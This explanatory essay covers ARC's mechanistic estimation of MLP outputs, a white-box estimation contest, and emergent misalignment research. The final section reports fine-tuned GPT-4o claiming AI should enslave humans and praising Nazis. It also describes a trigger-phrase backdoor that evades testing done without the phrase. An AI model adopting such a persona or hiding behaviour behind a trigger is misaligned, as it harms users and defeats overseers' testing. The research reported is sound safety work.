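The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to use a network's weights to predict the average of each output over all possible inputs. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made only of layers of neurons, with no attention. Their weights are random, and their inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

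The usual method is to sample inputs and run the network on them. ARC's algorithm starts with what is known about the inputs and works out the statistics of each layer in turn, without running the network.

The average output of a first-layer neuron is easy to calculate from its weights. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The sum $3x_1 + 4x_2$ then follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The average of ReLU over such a curve is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 1.99 here. Estimating this average to within 0.03 by sampling would take about 10,000 runs.

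The second layer is harder because ReLU has cut off half of each bell curve. Suppose a neuron there computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are outputs of two independent first-layer neurons whose sums have a standard deviation of 1. Treating $a - b$ as a bell curve gives an average output of 0.33, but the correct average is 0.28. If the neuron instead adds 100 such outputs and subtracts 100 others, the same approximation is off by only about 0.05%, because a sum of many independent numbers is close to a bell curve.

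That is why the method suits wide networks. ARC also tracks how the values of neurons in a layer vary together and the main ways they depart from a bell curve, such as being lopsided. Small errors still build up from layer to layer, so the method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper.

For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently precise answer, sampling takes time proportional to the square of the network's width, while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't tried to make the code fast.

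The method has a bigger advantage for rare events. If something happens once in a million inputs, 10,000 samples will probably miss it. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability that small to within 30%.

This is a real prediction from the weights, but the networks were untrained, and a builder could already say that random weights would produce no particular skill. Training can create departures from the bell curve that the algorithm doesn't track. ARC would have to add them as training goes on, and it hasn't yet found a way to do this. Even its trained network with 432 weights is only partly understood.

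### Prediction without human understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in averages because it worries about rare disasters. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then one in $10^{18}$, and nobody could run the model often enough to see it. But someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the estimates.

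A person can follow that example, but ARC doesn't expect people to follow explanations of real networks. It imagines these being as large as the network and possibly just as hard to read. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate.

ARC wants the algorithm to work from the network's structure, and calls this approach mechanistic. Suppose that what you know about a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs you try. Someone who relies on sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those hundred inputs and still use an average of 0 for the rest, until it had an explanation for the 1s.

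ARC conjectures that an estimator of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a good enough explanation. ARC reasons that a large discrepancy must have a cause. If a large circuit outputs 1 only 49% of the time when simple reasoning predicts 50%, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the circuit's structure explains it, or the output depends on so few cases that the estimator can check them.

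Nobody has proved this, partly because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC had hoped to avoid that problem with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for any estimator that beats sampling by the required margin, a purely mathematical property. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the stronger conjecture, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean.

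The counterexample doesn't affect the weaker conjecture. Hilton and colleagues also found several problems where the extra speed is possible, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. They spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture and now consider that a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling it.

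### A contest between formulas and sampling

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition company AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on ARC's algorithm. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks, using any method within a fixed limit on arithmetic. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

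The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling did better than formulas. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* confirms that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* is one team's account of improving its score by a factor of 23 after switching from formulas to sampling.

The successful entrants chose inputs using the fact that these networks have no biases, rather than just picking them at random. Without biases, doubling an input doubles every value in the network, so only the input's direction matters. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods (jamesrahenry, 2026), reports that one entrant proved that no fixed set of that size could do more than about 0.02%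 better in an idealised version of the problem. So even the samplers relied on knowledge of the architecture that anyone who had written the forward pass would have.

Another team took an estimator that tracks only each neuron's average and how the neurons vary together, and gave it the true values of both at every layer. Even with those values, which no real entry could know, it would have placed about fifth on the leaderboard, so better engineering alone couldn't have put this kind of formula first.

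jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311, then compared the two approaches on networks of different shapes. Formulas did better up to a depth of about 24 layers at a width of 64, and beyond 48 layers at a width of 1,024. The shape used in phase 1 was almost exactly on the boundary, before allowing for the cleverest kinds of sampling.

For phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give formulas a better chance. This worked, and 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that formulas beat sampling about 200-fold at the new size. 504aldo was around tenth on the public leaderboard in September, but the prizes depended on a final run with networks that nobody had seen.

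These results suggest that ARC was right about wide networks and too optimistic about deep ones. They also show that an entrant could predict a network's average output well without having written the estimator or being able to justify every part of it. In phase 1, two teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times as accurate, and jamesrahenry says that nobody can derive the number. In phase 2, 504aldo halved the error by assuming that one complicated table was roughly a multiple of another, but doesn't know why this holds. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code.

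### When training changes more than intended

Sometimes a result surprises people before anyone has thought to ask for a prediction. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be helpful, on 6,000 programming exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. None of the exchanges mentioned AI or harming people.

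Afterwards, the model sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis, and dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance.

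The researchers varied the training to find out what mattered:

| Further training | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Code with hidden flaws | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| The same flawed code, but users asked for it for a security class | Almost none |
| Flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase | Almost none, unless the question contained the phrase |

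In the third row, the model learned to write the same flawed code, but the users' requests made the code honest and useful, and the wider change didn't occur. So learning to write insecure code wasn't enough to cause that change. The fourth row shows that a developer could miss the problem completely by testing the model without the phrase.

Nothing in the training code rules this out. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the examples, so training can make any change to the weights that improves those predictions, even if it also affects other behaviour. A builder could therefore have predicted that training on code might change other behaviour, since the same weights produce both. But they couldn't have told from the recipe that this particular change would occur, or how often.

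Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published also found the result highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with other training data, such as bad medical advice, and in a model with only half a billion weights, so it isn't specific to GPT-4o or to training on code.

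Later research partly explains what happens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after the harmful training. One feature, which was most active for quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active after the training. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the altered model reduced them. The model seems to have learned to play a bad character, which would explain why its harmful behavior extends beyond insecure code. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

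Training a model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but they had to penalize changes to its other answers. Behaving badly in general fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights. If a model already has a way to represent a bad character, strengthening that representation may be easier than learning an exception for medicine.

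These explanations account for a result people already knew. Predicting similar side effects in advance is a stricter test, and a small contest tried it in autumn 2026. The organisers trained a model to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured how the others changed. Before the results were public, entrants predicted the changes or submitted a theory for an AI to turn into predictions. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports how well the entrants ranked the side effects, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and the highest achievable score was 0.85.

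An outside entry called Quine scored 0.36, but it left 672 predictions blank. If a blank counts as predicting no change, its score falls to 0.28, and one of the organisers' theories, based on human psychology, comes first with 0.30. So people can now predict these side effects better than chance, but when they train a model to have more of one tendency, they would still often be wrong about which others will change most.
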